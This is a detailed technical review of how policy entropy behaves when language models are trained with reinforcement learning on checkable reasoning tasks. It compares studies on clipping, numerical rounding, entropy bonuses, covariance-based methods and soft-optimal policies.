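Random rewards attracted attention because they sometimes raise test scores, as *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The improvement largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

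Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clip-high, which limits how much a token's probability can rise in proportion to its old probability. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 in one batch, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. On this account, clipping amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen's maths models, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to work well.

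Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject part of this explanation. They agree with Park and colleagues that clipping lowers the policy's entropy under random rewards, but they analyze mainly the upper clip and conclude that clipping in general reduces entropy. Park and colleagues' runs show that this conclusion is too broad, since entropy rises when only the lower clip is active.

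The two papers also explain the covariance rule's failure differently. Chen and colleagues give two reasons, that the rule ignores clipping and that it keeps only first-order terms. In Park and colleagues' derivation, clipping alone is enough to explain the failure, because the clipping terms are first-order. Higher-order terms may even have the opposite effect, raising entropy, in states where one action is much more likely than the others. For example, if two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, shifting the log-odds by 0.5, up or down with equal chance, raises average entropy from 0.325 to 0.333.

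Chen and colleagues say that clipping cannot teach the model anything when rewards are random. They derive an upper bound on the total correction that clip-high makes to the objective and argue that this correction is too small to act as a learning signal. The bound is loose because it contains one over the smallest token probability, which is at least 150,000 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Their experiments, on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, are stronger evidence than the bound.

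The sharpest disagreement is about what raises the scores. Park and colleagues suggest that training on random rewards may mainly reduce entropy, which in turn changes how the model reasons. Chen and colleagues find that lower entropy doesn't guarantee better performance. Park and colleagues' own results fit Chen and colleagues' finding, because entropy fell in their Llama and OLMo models, and Shao and colleagues saw little or no improvement in those families.

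Chen and colleagues report gains in Llama and QwQ models too, which would mean that the effect isn't confined to Qwen's maths models. This matters because another explanation for the gains is that the Qwen models had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean benchmark. The studies used different prompts, limits and models, and it was still unclear in October 2026 why scores rise. The fall in entropy is much better established, and it means that a policy's growing certainty need not reflect any difference in value.

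### A bound on the change per batch

Petrenko and colleagues approach clipping from another side and ask how far entropy can move in one batch. Suppose that every action's ratio stays inside the limits. Then

H_new = −Σ π_new log π_new ≤ −Σ π_new log π_old ≤ (1 + ε_high) H_old

The first inequality holds because the gap between its two sides is a KL divergence, and the second because no new probability exceeds 1 + ε_high times the old one. Swapping the two policies gives the other half:

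H_old ≤ H_new / (1 − ε_low), so H_new ≥ (1 − ε_low) H_old

With limits of 0.2, entropy can't fall by more than 20% in a batch.

The proof is correct, but clipping does not enforce its premise. Clipping does not guarantee that probability ratios stay within the limits, and it acts only on the actions that the policy sampled. Suppose a state has two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the batch contains only the first, with a positive advantage. The first action's ratio cannot exceed 1.11, which is below the upper limit, so the clip never acts and repeated steps can raise the action's probability to 0.99. The other action's ratio has then dropped to 0.1, far below the lower limit, and entropy has fallen by 83%.

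Even where the bound holds, entropy can collapse. If entropy falls 20% in each batch, 89% of it is gone after ten batches. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lost about the same share, nearly 90%, over an entire training run.

They also use the bound to explain DAPO, whose unequal clipping limits leave more room for entropy to rise than to fall. But the bound gives only a range of possible changes, so the explanation also needs something like Park and colleagues' decomposition, which gives the direction of the actual change.

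### Rounding can tighten the upper limit

Petrenko and colleagues found something more surprising in their own training program. Many programs store a model's outputs in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. This is the default in a common setup, Hugging Face's Accelerate library with the FSDP2 system for training on several processors. The program then calculates the probability ratio from two rounded log-probabilities.

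They prove that this makes the measured ratio too high on average. Rounding errors in the logarithms are positive as often as negative, but the exponential function magnifies the positive ones more. Favoured tokens therefore seem to reach their upper limit early and disfavoured tokens their lower limit late. In their measurements, rounding increased clipping at the upper limit and reduced it at the lower limit. This is the opposite of DAPO's adjustment, and it lowers entropy.

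The average bias seems too small to explain this by itself. For a token with a probability near 0.01, bfloat16 stores log-probabilities in steps of 0.031, which makes the ratio too high by only 0.008% on average, according to Petrenko and colleagues' formula. The steps themselves matter more, because the measured ratio for such a token can be 1.245 or 1.284 but nothing in between. An upper limit of 1.28 therefore takes effect when the measured ratio jumps to 1.284. Depending on how the two log-probabilities round, this happens at a true ratio anywhere between 1.245 and 1.284, or about 1.264 on average. By the same reasoning, the lower limit of 0.8 takes effect at a true ratio of about 0.791 on average.

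Both shifts match the observed results, but the match depends on where the limits fall between the rounding steps. For this token, an upper limit of 1.25 would also take effect at about 1.264, so the same rounding would loosen the clip.

Rounding changed the clipping decision for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when Petrenko and colleagues kept the outputs in full precision and also switched training to *float16*, a 16-bit format with steps one eighth the size, the entropy of Qwen3-8B trained with DAPO no longer collapsed on the app-operating tasks in AppWorld. Instead, it rose rapidly, averaged over three seeds.

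The reversal came from both changes together, and float16 both makes the ratios more precise and reduces the mismatch between the program that generates the answers and the one that trains on them. The output rounding made no measurable difference to RLOO, which never clips because it takes only one step per batch. This supports the view that the rounding acts through clipping. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that numerical imprecision caused some of the entropy collapses in earlier papers.

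## What happens to entropy when language models are trained to reason?

A language model's entropy usually falls close to zero when engineers train it to reason without trying to keep its entropy up. Entropy falls most early in training, when accuracy also improves most, and a simple formula can link the two. But under other training settings entropy holds steady or rises, and models with very different entropies can be about equally accurate. Average entropy is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy reasons, though it is a better guide to how varied its answers are.

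### Eleven models and one formula

Cui and colleagues made the broadest measurement. They trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems with checkable answers. In each round they sampled eight answers to each of 512 prompts and discarded the prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. They set both clipping limits to 0.2 and used no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

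On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, those shares had reached 94% and 93%. A given answer earns the same reward at step 200 as at step 2,400, so the difference in entropy between those steps reflects how long training has run, not the rewards.

Cui and colleagues then plotted accuracy on held-out problems, R, against entropy, H, and found that each run followed the curve

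R = −a exp(H) + b

with two fitted coefficients for more than 200 data points. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 6% at an entropy of 1, 27% at 0.5 and 38% at 0.1. When entropy reaches zero there is none left to trade, so the formula implies a ceiling of b − a, which is 40% here.

GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm, PRIME, gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that a and b depend on the model and the data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size. Cui and colleagues propose using small models to predict how well large ones will do.

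They also tested whether the start of a run predicts the rest, by fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and predicting the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in programming. For the final score, it was 0.5 points in maths and 1.9 in programming.

These errors are small, but 36 steps is 15% of such a run, and if the runs followed the average pattern, about three quarters of the change had already happened by then. A more telling test would compare the forecast with one from a levelling-off curve fitted only to accuracy and step number. The exponential shape is also hard to verify. Between entropies of 0 and 0.5, exp(H) deviates from a straight line by at most about 6% of its range, so a line would fit nearly as well.

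Cui and colleagues warn that the formula may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with data from other policies.

### Two ways to get such a curve

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives the formula from a model of training in which the policy chooses among many solution strategies, each with an average success rate f. After time T of training with the natural policy gradient, a strategy's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(Tf). This is the exponential form from the section on training time.

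Suppose all the strategies start out equally likely, and their success rates are evenly spread just below the best rate, b. As training continues, the policy concentrates on strategies whose success rates are within about 1/T of b. The average shortfall, b − R, and the effective number of strategies, exp(H), are then both proportional to 1/T. So b − R is proportional to exp(H), which is Cui and colleagues' formula. If the success rates are spread differently, exp(H) becomes exp(H/κ), where κ depends on how quickly the number of strategies falls as success rates approach b.

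The derivation holds only while the policy still uses many strategies. At zero entropy, the policy in this model uses only the best strategy, so its accuracy is b, whereas the fitted formula gives b − a. The ceiling is therefore an extrapolation to a point the derivation doesn't cover. Liu also uses H for the entropy of the choice of strategy, while Cui and colleagues averaged entropy over tokens.

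The same model predicts that entropy will rise before it falls if the more successful strategies start out less likely, as in the earlier example where the better of two actions began with a probability of 0.1.

A second explanation needs no theory of training at all. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split average token entropy by whether the answer turned out to be right:

H = p H_right + (1 − p) H_wrong

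where p is the share of right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms each, and in all 12 resulting models, wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones.

Suppose average entropy is 0.3 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones, and training changes neither. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, overall average entropy falls from 0.54 to 0.36, and plotting accuracy against entropy gives a straight line. Higher accuracy causes the lower entropy here, because the model gives fewer of the uncertain, wrong answers. This effect may account for part of the relationship between accuracy and entropy, but it can't explain a fall to near zero, because average entropy can't drop below 0.3 unless right answers also become less random.

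### What speeds up the fall

The number of gradient steps on each batch strongly affects how fast entropy falls. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With one step per batch, entropy declined gradually and test scores kept improving. With two or four steps, entropy fell to very low values within a few batches, and test scores no longer improved consistently.

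The Skywork team increased the number of steps per batch in two ways, by splitting the batch into smaller pieces and by going over it repeatedly. Entropy collapsed in both cases. To test whether the small pieces were the cause, they trained with equally small batches but took only one step on each, and entropy didn't collapse. This suggests that the collapse came from training on data generated by an earlier version of the model. Collecting four times as many prompts per batch, while still taking four steps, didn't help and may have made entropy fall faster.

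With one step per batch, using 16, 32 or 64 prompts, or 4, 8 or 16 answers to each, made little difference. The sampling temperature mattered more. It divides the logits before the program picks a token and is unrelated to τ, the weight on entropy. At a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, entropy either started very low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps, and learning was slower and eventually stalled.

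Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also varied the number of updates per batch, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are the averages over five maths benchmarks, where mean accuracy is the share of all 64 attempts that were correct:

| Updates per batch | Entropy | Mean accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
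| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |

With more updates, entropy fell faster, as in the Skywork experiments, and pass@64 was worse, but mean accuracy didn't drop. Training length may partly explain the disagreement, since Skywork's one-step runs did better only after many training steps.

Extra updates per batch seem to speed up whatever change in entropy is already happening, whether up or down. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates per batch. Removing both clips gave an entropy of 0.067, compared with about 0.02 under the usual limits. This fits the earlier finding that symmetric clipping lowers entropy overall.

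The variety of the training problems also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes, some random and some made of similar problems. Smaller subsets led to lower entropy, and so did similar problems at all but one of the sizes they tried. Accuracy changed much less. A model trained on 616 similar problems did about as well as one trained on the full set of roughly 17,000.

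### Rewarded tokens

Jin and colleagues identify tokens with positive advantages as the main driver of collapse. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Ordinary GRPO with four updates ended at 0.018, so including the tokens with negative advantages did little to keep entropy up. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment with right and wrong answers.

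Their explanation is that most sampled tokens are already likely. The fall in entropy therefore comes specifically from rewarding likely tokens, since rewarding rare ones usually raises entropy.

Yu and colleagues ran the best numerical test of the covariance rule so far. They used the logit changes across the whole vocabulary to predict, to first order, how entropy changed between successive checkpoints in 11 runs. The predicted direction was right in 42 of 44 cases, and the typical error in size was 12.7%. This confirms the formula that links logit changes to entropy, but it doesn't test the further assumption that logit changes are proportional to advantages.

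### Where in the text entropy is lost

Most tokens have almost no entropy to lose. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured a million tokens of reasoning and found that about half had an entropy below 0.01, while the top fifth were above 0.672. The lower half therefore adds at most 0.005 to the average entropy, and the top fifth adds at least 0.134. The low-entropy tokens mostly complete a word or phrase, while the high-entropy ones often connect two steps of reasoning. The paper calls the high-entropy ones *forking tokens* because the reasoning can go in different directions from there.

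Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) conclude in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* that collapse comes from premature overconfidence at a small number of such decision points. Their method, SCOPE, scores every token and applies a KL penalty only to about the top 5%. Penalising only these tokens kept reasoning diverse and improved maths scores in models of several sizes and designs, including some trained on their own feedback without an answer checker.

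A penalty on 5% of tokens can also affect the others, because they share parameters, so this success doesn't prove that entropy falls only at those tokens. But it fits Cui and colleagues' finding that a tiny fraction of tokens accounts for much of the covariance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, reaches a similar conclusion. No constant entropy bonus worked in those runs, because small ones didn't stop the collapse and large ones made the output incoherent. The account attributes this to applying the same pressure to every token when the problem lies with particular ones.

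### Overconfidence

Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave right answers a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that training raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident, but its confidence became a less reliable sign of whether an answer was right. This miscalibration, as they call it, was worst when they used a negative entropy bonus to speed up entropy collapse, and it became milder as they raised the bonus to 0.001 and then 0.002.

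Some of this is arithmetic. The average of minus log-probability over sampled tokens estimates entropy. If that average is 0.018 and half the answers are right, the averages for right and wrong answers can't differ by more than 0.036. The gap must therefore shrink to zero as entropy does, whatever information the model has about which answers are right.

Yu and colleagues found that wrong answers have higher token entropy than right ones, even when they compared answers to the same questions. In that comparison, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 models. The two exceptions were the models that had lost nearly all their entropy.

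The narrowing gap is also the opposite of what training towards a soft-optimal policy should produce. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the soft-optimal formula with a reference policy adds 1/τ to the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one for any given prompt, which widens the gap. Jin and colleagues' averages are only indirect evidence, because they combine different prompts and divide by answer length, but they give little reason to infer reward from a trained model's confidence.

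### Low entropy with normal accuracy

The models that lost nearly all their entropy in Yu and colleagues' comparison came from an algorithm called GTPO. Its entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training. The results below are for the MATH-500 benchmark, where "single answer" is accuracy when the model always picks the likeliest token. The last column estimates how much of the original variety of correct solution strategies the model kept:

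| Model | Single answer | pass@64 | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100% |
| 3B, GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2% |
| 3B, GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7% |
| 7B, before training | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100% |
| 7B, GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6% |
| 7B, GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9% |

GTPO was about as accurate as GRPO on a single answer, but it solved fewer problems within 64 attempts (pass@64) and kept fewer strategies. Across the algorithms, models that kept more variety tended to have a higher pass@64, though each size had only five or six models to compare. Every algorithm reduced variety at least slightly.

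Higher entropy didn't reliably bring higher accuracy either. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3B but ended with one of the lowest entropies. Each setting had only one training run, and some benchmarks have only a few dozen questions, so the exact rankings mean little. The GTPO result is more convincing because it appears at both model sizes and the losses in pass@64 are larger than the losses in accuracy.

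Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern. During training, the rank correlation between entropy and mean accuracy was +0.42 on the 2024 AIME, −0.13 on another maths competition, −0.89 on programming and +0.63 on following instructions. The correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five maths benchmarks, between 0.13 and 0.59. The model trained only on maths, so the programming and instruction results may partly reflect changes in those skills during training that were unrelated to entropy.

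### Stable entropy with reasoning that ignores the question

Entropy can also look healthy while reasoning gets worse. A policy that picks at random among four stock plans, whatever the puzzle, has the same entropy as one that picks among four plans suited to the puzzle. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call the first case *template collapse* and separate the two with a standard identity:

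H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. Entropy measurements track the last term, the average randomness of the reasoning once the input is known. The middle term is the *mutual information*, or how much the reasoning reveals about which input it came from, and it is zero in the stock-plan case.

Wang and colleagues estimate it by calculating how likely the model would have been to write each piece of reasoning in response to every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the input, the prompt that produced it should usually give it the highest probability.

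They trained models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on tasks that included box-pushing puzzles, navigation and maths. Mutual information fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and prompt filters, the rank correlation with success was +0.39 for the best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy. Since 0.39 is modest, mutual information is also an incomplete guide to success.

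Their explanation involves the entropy bonus. If all the answers to a prompt earn about the same reward, the reward has little influence on the update. They measured the gradients and confirmed that those from the entropy and KL terms stay about the same size for every prompt, so these terms dominate when the rewards are similar. The bonus then keeps the policy random in ways that don't depend on the question. An observer can learn about the training settings from this randomness, but almost nothing about the value of different answers.

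### When entropy rises

Entropy can also rise until training fails. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B in which the reward suddenly dropped by more than half and stayed low. They chose DAPO settings that failed this way. In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed.

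They then used a single-token formula, like the one in the section on why entropy falls, to predict how each update would change entropy. Removing the updates that would raise entropy most kept all four runs stable. When they also removed the updates that would lower it most, all four runs failed earlier than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, the unfiltered run failed after about 500 steps and the run with both filters failed after about 250.

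The second filter removed even more updates and made things worse, so gentler training alone can't explain why filtering helps. Rising entropy seems to have contributed to the failure in these runs. The Skywork team also saw entropy eventually shoot up and the model break down when they added a constant entropy bonus to a partly trained maths model, using coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Entropy rose faster with larger coefficients.

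### Does lost entropy cause the performance ceiling?

Cui and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has no built-in ceiling, and that models stop improving because they run out of entropy and no longer explore. The Skywork team found that runs whose entropy collapsed faster generally scored worse. In an early experiment, an entropy bonus of 0.005 preserved more entropy than one of 0.001 and gave better test scores.

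There is a plausible mechanism. Nearly identical answers mostly earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no gradient.

But the same mechanism can make entropy and accuracy level off together without one causing the other. With eight answers and a success rate of p, the chance that all eight get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 85% when p is either 0.02 or 0.98. A model that has mastered most of its training problems therefore stops changing, and so do its entropy and test scores. More entropy wouldn't necessarily help such a model, which might need harder problems instead.

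Direct attempts to keep entropy high have had mixed results. In Cui and colleagues' tests, an entropy bonus of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't beat the other runs. Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus during training to keep entropy near its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy still improved, so a model can improve without losing entropy. This run scored 34.0 on the 2024 AIME, against 31.4 for ordinary GRPO, whose entropy was near zero, but over all five maths benchmarks the scores were 45.4 and 45.0. The difference in pass@64 was larger, at 73.8 against 71.3.

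Together with the GTPO results, this suggests that lost entropy limits the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts more than its average accuracy. It could still hold back accuracy in longer training runs, where a model needs varied answers to keep learning.

However, Chen and colleagues note that several studies found benefits from reducing entropy, and *ERR+* (2026) cites work in which minimising entropy alone improved reasoning. This can happen if a model's most likely answers are already its best ones, because favouring those answers more strongly raises accuracy even if the model learns nothing new.

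In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) looked at entropy before reinforcement learning begins. They trained two coding models on worked examples for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with reinforcement learning. In the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, longer initial training raised first-try accuracy and lowered entropy, but the best pass@10 it later reached fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

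Higher starting entropy was associated with higher pass@10 later (rank correlation +0.69). First-try accuracy before reinforcement learning predicted later pass@10 about as well, but in the opposite direction (−0.75). Low entropy and high first-try accuracy could both be signs of the same overtraining. Adding an entropy bonus during reinforcement learning didn't rescue the most heavily trained version, which is hard to explain if low entropy was the only problem. Aphale and Liu note that low entropy is also consistent with the network having lost some of its ability to learn.

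## Do methods that keep entropy up make the policy soft-optimal?

Most methods that keep entropy up don't make the policy soft-optimal. They slow training down or treat some tokens differently, and neither makes log-odds proportional to differences in value. An entropy bonus and a KL penalty do have exponential targets, but in a language model the bonus's target can be a policy that mostly writes nonsense, and common implementations compute the wrong gradient for the KL penalty.

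### The plain entropy bonus

The coefficient of an entropy bonus is hard to set for a language model. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, 0.005 held it steady and 0.01 made it explode. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), 0.001 was safe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but at 0.005 entropy exploded by step 40. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) also saw entropy explode when they added an entropy term to GRPO. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that training became unstable with a coefficient of 0.05, and that a bonus can push the policy all the way to making every token equally likely.

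The right coefficient also depends on the training data. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning models, describes two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same entropy bonus. Entropy fell in the run trained only on maths and rose sharply in the run trained on maths and code. This fits the slope condition from the section on why entropy falls, because the slope between advantage and log-probability changes with the problems but the coefficient doesn't.

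### Why the usable range is so narrow

At any point in a text, nearly all of the tokens a model could write next are wrong. *TRE* (2026) puts a typical vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens and argues that the entropy bonus shifts probability to the long tail of wrong tokens.

Suppose one token is sensible, and each of 150,000 stray tokens has a value 0.05 lower. The gap is small because the model usually recovers from a single stray token. At the bonus's fixed point, the odds of one stray token against the sensible one are exp(−0.05/τ). Adding up all the stray tokens gives:

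| Coefficient τ | Total probability of stray tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0.003 | 0.9% |
| 0.004 | 36% |
| 0.005 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |

The bonus has almost no effect until τ approaches 0.05/log(150,000), or about 0.004, and then the stray tokens get most of the probability. But a bonus of that size is still far too weak to preserve real alternatives. If two sensible tokens differ in value by 0.5, a coefficient of 0.004 allows log-odds of 125 between them, so the policy can still become almost certain to choose the better one.

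In this example, the policy whose entropy has exploded is the soft-optimal one. At τ = 0.005, a soft-optimal policy writes a stray token 87% of the time, because the bonus it gains from the extra entropy exceeds the reward it loses through mistakes. Training would approach this policy slowly at first, since the gradient on each logit is proportional to the token's probability. That may be why entropy in the Skywork team's runs rose sharply only after a delay.

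The problem is worse for long answers. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being a stray the model can't recover from, strays ruin 0.3% of 32-token answers, 5% of 512-token answers and 56% of 8,192-token answers. *TRE* reports a similar pattern. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a coefficient of 0.0001 improved results with a 32-token limit on answers, but not with a 512-token limit. Length isn't the only factor, though, because coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 both helped on maths problems with a 512-token limit.

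*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a remedy that leaves out the tail by calculating entropy only over a smaller set of tokens, chosen according to the input. Such a bonus could at best make the policy soft-optimal among those tokens.

High entropy doesn't guarantee varied reasoning either. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) looked at which words appeared at high-entropy positions during a DAPO run. At step 20 they were varied and included "wait" and "perhaps". Between steps 80 and 200, they narrowed to stock connectives such as "so" and "let". The paper links this narrowing to an entropy explosion.

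### Adjusting the coefficient during training

Since no fixed coefficient works everywhere, the Skywork team adjusted the coefficient automatically, using a rule that Jin and colleagues describe. The engineer picks a target entropy, and the program measures entropy at every step. If entropy is below the target, the program applies the bonus and raises its coefficient by a fixed amount for the next step. Otherwise, it turns the bonus off and lowers the stored coefficient by the same amount.

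In their main run, Jin and colleagues set the target entropy to the model's starting value of 0.37. Entropy first dropped sharply, then rose and fluctuated around the target, and average accuracy matched that of ordinary GRPO. A second run with a target of 0.2 scored 43.1, against 45.0 for GRPO, so holding entropy up didn't reliably help.

In principle, this method could produce a soft-optimal policy. Among all policies with a given entropy in a one-step problem, the one with the highest reward has the exponential form, and its temperature is the price of entropy that makes the policy hit the target. If the coefficient settled and training converged, the log-odds would all share that temperature, and an observer could look it up in the training log. (In longer tasks the result would be the naive fixed point, because the bonus still ignores future entropy.)

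But a controller that keeps switching the entropy bonus on and off doesn't give the policy a constant temperature. Even at a constant temperature, the log-odds between actions with very different values would take far too long to reach their targets, as in the two-action example in the section on training time.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues target the few tokens that lower entropy most. They identify these tokens by the per-token covariance score described in the section on why entropy falls.

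Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to two for every 10,000 tokens in the batch, and removes them from the gradient. KL-Cov keeps every token but, on those with the highest scores, adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the batch. The penalty applied to the top 0.2% of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

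Cui and colleagues trained both models on maths with eight updates per batch. Average scores over seven benchmarks were:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with upper limit 0.28 | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

When entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. The gains were larger in the bigger model, which Cui and colleagues attribute to its greater potential from pretraining.

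The gains did not appear in Jin and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Cov had the same average accuracy as GRPO (45.0) and KL-Cov was lower (43.5), although both raised pass@64, from GRPO's 71.3 to 75.8 and 74.4 respectively. They also tried ignoring a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages. This reached an average accuracy of 44.9, so choosing tokens by covariance may matter less for accuracy than the rationale for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov suggests.

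Clip-Cov can also fail outright. In Yu and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and didn't recover. Answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that ended with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer was wrong, the rewards within nearly every group were identical, so those groups gave no reward gradient. Clip-Cov only removes updates, so it could not push the policy back. This was a single run, and Clip-Cov did well with the smaller model.

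Verma (2026) reports better results with Clip-Cov in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account. Entropy collapsed in the first version of a search agent and exploded in the second and third, but it settled into a damped oscillation in the fifth, which used Clip-Cov.

Neither method makes training converge to a soft-optimal policy. Clip-Cov removes a few updates, but the rest still raise the probability of the better action. KL-Cov's penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, so it resets to zero with each new batch. With exact gradients and enough time, the policy would still choose the better action almost every time, whether the reward gap was 0.01 or 1. The entropy left at the end of training depends on how much these methods slowed its fall.

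### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues object to the ordinary bonus partly because its coefficient is fixed and partly because it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of memory. Their method, REPO, replaces each token's advantage A with

A − βL, where L = log π + H

This needs only the log-probability of the sampled token. If β were constant, it would be an entropy bonus with coefficient β, but β varies in both versions of REPO.

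REPO-D chooses β in each state to cancel the predicted change in entropy. If it did this perfectly, each state would keep its starting entropy while the policy reached the highest reward possible at that entropy. The probabilities in each state would then be exponential in value, but each state's temperature would depend on how random the base model was there. An observer could therefore compare gaps between actions only within a state.

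REPO-R sets β = ζ|A|, where ζ is a small number that is the same for all tokens. This reinforces rare tokens more when their advantage is positive and penalizes them less when it is negative. For example, if ζ is 0.05 and a rare token has L = −4, REPO-R raises an advantage of +1 to 1.2 and an advantage of −1 to −0.8.

This keeps entropy up, but at the cost of the information in the log-odds. Suppose there are two actions with a reward gap D, and the better one has probability p and log-odds z. With exact averages, the adjusted advantages are (1 − p)D[1 − ζ(1 − p)z] for the better action and −pD[1 − ζpz] for the worse one. The policy stops changing when they are equal, which happens when

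z = 1 / (ζ [p² + (1 − p)²])

The reward gap cancels out, so at ζ = 0.05 the log-odds settle at 20 whether the gap is 1 or 0.01. With an ordinary entropy bonus, the log-odds would be 100 times larger for the gap of 1 than for the gap of 0.01.

A controller measures entropy in the first iteration, then doubles ζ whenever entropy is below that level and halves it whenever entropy is above. Once ζ is small enough, the controller can flip the sign of ζ so that REPO pushes entropy down instead of up.

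Petrenko and colleagues' other method, ADAPO, adjusts the upper clipping limit during training. The limit starts at DAPO's 0.28 and moves up or down by 5% at a time, staying between 0.2 and 0.32. Clipping doesn't change where exact gradients vanish, so ADAPO changes the path of training but doesn't add a soft-optimal target.

In tests with Qwen3 models, REPO-R and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO and DAPO, the algorithms they modify. The benefit was clearest when Petrenko and colleagues trained a model on maths and then on AppWorld, or the reverse. Models trained with GRPO did much worse in the second stage, while REPO-R models could still explore. However, RLOO with no entropy control had the best AppWorld score, solving 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

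### Equal entropy, different policies

Holding entropy at a target fixes one number. Soft-optimality requires much more, because the advantage of every action must be a linear function of its log-probability, with the same slope τ in every state. In the earlier game with payoffs of 2 for left, 1 for the middle and 0 for right, these two policies have the same entropy:

| | Soft-optimal policy | Another policy |
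|---|---|---|
| Probability of left | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| Probability of middle | 0.245 | 0.155 |
| Probability of right | 0.090 | 0.155 |
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Average reward | 1.575 | 1.536 |
| Slope from left to middle | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Slope from middle to right | 1.0 | none (equal probabilities) |

Each slope is the payoff difference divided by the log-odds. The soft-optimal policy's slopes are equal, so an observer can recover both payoff differences up to a common scale. An observer of the other policy would conclude that middle and right have the same payoff. Entropy doesn't depend on which action has which probability. A policy that went right with probability 0.665 and left with 0.090 would also have an entropy of 0.832, although it would choose the worst action most often.

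Fixing a policy's entropy in one state removes only one degree of freedom. That leaves one with three actions, and 149,998 with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Entropy controllers don't fix the entropy in each state, because they track only its average over all the tokens in a batch.

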